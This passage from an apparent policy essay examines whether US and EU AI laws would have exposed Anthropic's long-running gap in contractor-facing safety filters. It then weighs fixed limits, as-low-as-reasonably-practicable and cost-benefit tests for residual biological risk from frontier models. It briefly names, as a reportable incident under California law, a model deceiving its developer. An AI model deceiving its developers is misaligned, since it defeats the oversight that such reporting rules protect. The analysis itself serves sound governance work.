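| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Send model reports to the regulator; use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Possible, because the regulator can investigate |

Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new model has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. It can comply by disclosing that none did. The law's ban on misleading statements covers the content of a rating, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic would have a strong case that it gave the February rating in good faith. It is more debatable whether the rating was reasonable, because nobody had sent a test prompt through the contractors' platforms.

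California's incident reports probably wouldn't have revealed the gap either. The statute's critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases such a risk. Filters that don't run for eleven months, with no known harm, don't fit any category. Anthropic's June framework has a similar list with the same omission. A simple improvement would be to require developers to report any long failure of a safeguard that a published rating relies on.

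New York's law sets a faster deadline, 72 hours, but has much the same limits. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The deadline makes a big difference once a company knows about an incident, but in February Anthropic didn't know about it.

Illinois goes further and is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who checked whether a company had followed its own safety framework could have discovered that contractors were using unfiltered models. But such an audit wouldn't necessarily settle whether "low" was the right word for the risk that remained when all the filters worked. That would require judging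 how much the models help attackers and how many people are likely to try, which compliance checks don't normally cover. The first audits are also more than a year away.

The European rules come closest to providing a test of whether a rating is true. Developers that sign the Code of Practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission could, in principle, demand most of the access that a full check needs. The public would see much less, because developers send the full reports to the regulator and publish summaries at most.

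GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that the rules give developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and describe biological risks. Developers' methods, baselines and formats differ so much that regulators struggle to compare results across companies. Developers have also concentrated on the public versions of their models and covered other uses less consistently, such as programmes that give vetted users looser safeguards. If the AI Office asks only about the public product, it could receive an accurate report and still miss a group like Anthropic's contractors.

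## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Suppose outside reviewers got everything they asked for and agreed that help from one developer's models creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people, an expected 100 deaths a year. People could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether the developer should keep running the models, because it doesn't include the models' benefits or the cost of making them safer.

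Calling a risk "very low but not negligible" doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. People usually ignore negligible risks, so a developer that calls a risk "not negligible" is conceding that it needs some justification. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a hazard as significant unless it both poses an extremely low or negligible risk compared with the background risks of life and raises no wider public concern. By that standard, the risk Anthropic described in February was significant, and someone had to decide whether it was worth taking.

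Regulators can set a fixed limit, require every reasonable precaution, or weigh costs against benefits. HSE combines all three.

### A fixed limit

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out "unacceptable" risks whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them, and usually doesn't require further action on "broadly acceptable" ones. The risks in between are "tolerable" if the people who create them keep them as low as reasonably practicable.

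| Field | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| British public | Death of a person exposed to the risk for society's benefit | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Both | Death of an individual, for the risk to be "broadly acceptable" | 1 in a million per year |
| Major British industrial sites | An accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |
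| Aviation | A catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| AI laws in California and New York | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No probability given |

The limits for workers and the public come from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. HSE calls its figures guidelines and says these two limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries keep risks well below them.

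The hypothetical pandemic is well within the limits for individual risk. Its 100 expected deaths a year, spread over about eight billion people, give each person an annual risk of 1 in 80 million, far below one in a million. But such limits work best for hazards that threaten a small group, such as the people living beside a chemical plant. HSE acknowledges that a risk can be low for each person and still be unacceptable in total.

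The limit for industrial sites is more relevant because it covers many deaths at once. It also allows the hypothetical risk if read literally, since 1 in 100,000 is 20 times lower than 1 in 5,000. But ten million deaths are much worse than 50. The simplest way to scale the limit is to keep the expected number of deaths constant. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year equals one expected death per century, so the limit for ten million deaths would be 1 in a billion per year. The hypothetical risk is 10,000 times higher than that.

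HSE based the site limit on a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk from these installations "just tolerable" after improvements. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even the risk of a dam bursting, so the scaled figure is not an official standard for pandemics. But it shows how much the answer depends on whether a limit gets stricter as the death toll rises.

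A strict limit is also hard to enforce. No developer could show with the kinds of evidence now available that its risk was below 1 in a billion per year, so such a limit would amount to a ban. Errors in the estimate matter under looser limits too. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the risk per person would be 1 in 800,000, which is slightly too high to be broadly acceptable, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 would exceed the site limit even without scaling.

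Frontier AI has no comparable limit for biological risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that aviation and nuclear power use numerical limits, while AI developers set thresholds for what a model can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that terms such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but can't be enforced consistently without numbers.

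In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose minimum standards for all developers, based on expected harm and adjusted for how a developer releases a model. They work through a numerical example for cyberattacks, with many assumed inputs, but find the evidence on biology too thin to justify any number.

### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE expects anyone responsible for a tolerable risk to keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. In its 2001 cost calculations, it valued preventing one death at about £1 million, and used a higher figure for risks that people particularly dread.

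At that value, removing the whole hypothetical risk would be worth £100 million a year. Suppose a better filter would halve the risk, preventing 50 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth £50 million. If the filter cost £20 million a year, the developer would have to install it. If it cost £60 million, the developer would probably still have to, because the cost would be only slightly more than the benefit. If it cost £5 billion, the developer could reasonably refuse.

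Two developers could therefore pose the same risk and get different verdicts if only one had taken every worthwhile precaution. Anthropic's contractor gap would have failed this test even if the risk had really been "very low", because Anthropic could have closed the gap with little effort, using filters it already had.

HSE also requires companies to assess the risk properly, using the best available evidence, and to review periodically whether new precautions have become practicable. Whatever the estimated risk, it first expects companies to follow authoritative good practice, meaning precautions set out in law, official guidance or recognised standards. This is harder to apply to AI because developers have largely written their own rules, and following good practice would prove little if the least careful companies defined it.

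### Costs and benefits

Under a pure cost-benefit test, the hypothetical risk is acceptable if the models' benefits are worth more than the expected harm. That harm is £100 million a year if we count only deaths and use HSE's 2001 value for preventing a death. The benefits of a popular AI model could easily exceed that.

A much more dangerous model could also pass a test that weighs benefits against expected harm. Valued at £1 million each, ten million deaths come to £10 trillion. If a company's models produced £100 billion of benefits a year, the test would allow it to run a 1 in 100 annual chance of killing ten million people. HSE objects to relying on this test alone because it sets no upper limit on risk. The test also ignores who gains and who loses, and most of the people who would die in a pandemic might never have used the model.

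| Test | Requirement | Hypothetical risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for each person | Below 1 in a million per year | 1 in 80 million | Broadly acceptable |
| Limit for accidents killing 50 or more | At most 1 in 5,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |
| Same limit, scaled to ten million deaths | At most 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100,000 | Fails by a factor of 10,000 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | No worthwhile precaution left undone | Depends on the developer | Fails if a cheap precaution is missing |
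| Costs and benefits | Benefits above £100 million a year | Depends on the models | Probably passes |

A developer seeking a favourable verdict would choose the first or last row, and a critic would choose the third. The middle course is harder to manipulate because the developer must say which precautions it has rejected and what they would have cost.

### Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test"

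In February, Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop and release its models passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It counted only the benefits it thought depended on Anthropic in particular, not those of the AI industry as a whole.

Anthropic says it puts extra effort into supporting beneficial uses, for example by offering discounts of 70–75% to nonprofits and tools to biologists. It develops safety practices that other companies can copy, including its filters, and argues that only a competitive company can show that such practices are affordable. It also tells governments and the public what its models can do, and thinks people take it more seriously because it builds some of the best models.

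Anthropic didn't put a value on any of these benefits or compare them with a figure for the risk. It argued that modest benefits were enough because the risks were low. It expected to need a more detailed case if the risks rose, and said that it didn't want to preserve its position "at all costs".

Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that, even if its own models are safe, it may help others build dangerous ones sooner. Competitors can train their models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic forbids, or work out how Anthropic made its improvements. Its commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry. Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk.

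Anthropic was unsure whether speeding up AI is good or bad overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study models before they become dangerous, to improve safeguards and to pass laws. But Anthropic thought faster progress might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring very advanced AI while computing power is still relatively scarce, which would limit how suddenly the AI could improve.

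This caveat could matter more than the direct risk. Suppose Anthropic's work led a competitor to release a poorly protected model one year earlier, and the model posed a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of the hypothetical pandemic. That extra year would add as much expected harm as a century at the 1 in 100,000 annual risk. Nobody knows whether Anthropic has had an effect of that size, but a cost-benefit test that leaves it out could easily give the wrong answer.

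### Who should weigh the benefits

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about risks and benefits in its August report. thezvi responded, "They would think that", and argued that the company can't be objective about its own benefits. He still saw some merit in several of its claims and could see both sides.

Anthropic has an unusually direct conflict of interest in this decision. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision. Many of the benefits on Anthropic's list also depend on the company staying at the frontier, so counting them favors decisions that keep it there. In September, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, which would give it another reason to conclude that it should continue.

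At Canvey Island, by contrast, Parliament discussed the risk and ministers decided it was tolerable. The ministers could have been wrong too, but they didn't own the installations and voters could remove them.

Anthropic's best reply is that stricter filters would block useful biology. As of February, it hadn't extended its filters to everything that might help someone design a novel weapon, because doing so could hold back beneficial research. It wasn't sure that any way of making that risk very low would do more good than harm. More than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days, so broad filters could affect a lot of legitimate work.

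If broader filters halved the hypothetical risk, they would prevent 50 expected deaths a year. If they also delayed treatments that would have saved 200 lives a year, they would do more harm than good. But if the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the same filters would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, and the delay would be worth accepting. Exemptions for vetted researchers would shorten the delay.

Anthropic's near-total block on biology questions in Claude Fable 5 makes it harder to dismiss its concern for scientists as an excuse for weak filters. That concern means someone has to weigh the lost research against the risk, but it doesn't follow that the company selling the model should have the final say.

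### When competitors have weaker safeguards

People also disagree about whether to apply these tests to the risk a developer adds (its marginal risk) or to the risk from the whole industry. The best argument for using marginal risk is that a developer could shut down without saving any lives if attackers switched to a competitor's models. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google has said its own framework will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

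*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that marginal risk is usually the better measure for dangers that existed before AI, as long as developers state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

But the same paper warns that if developers count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The baseline can also keep rising. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" objection to marginal risk, which is that many small increases can add up to a large one even if no single step seems unacceptable. If ten releases in a row each raised the industry's total risk by 20%, the total would end up about six times as high.

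Some developers' rules could let them discount a danger that another company's model already poses. Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers only "net new" outcomes, which people can't already bring about with existing tools. If "existing tools" includes other companies' models, then once one company releases a model that makes an attack possible, that attack would no longer count as a new danger from the next company's model. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly that governments never settled how much risk from AI the public should accept, and that talk of an arms race took the place of that decision and let developers lower their standards.

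Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to whether one company's withdrawal would help, but a poor guide to whether the industry's risk is acceptable. It's also a weak reason to omit a cheap precaution, because competitors' safeguards may improve and some attackers will use whichever model they already know. A developer that kept its own risk as low as reasonably practicable would be prepared for both.

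Anthropic's policy partly reflects these concerns. If the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic justifies continuing on the basis of marginal risk, the policy requires it to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. Anthropic must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

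The marginal-risk argument is weakest when a developer is well ahead of its competitors, because attackers then have no equally good alternative. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in that situation as needed, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise applies only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so a model that was far ahead only in biology wouldn't trigger it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.
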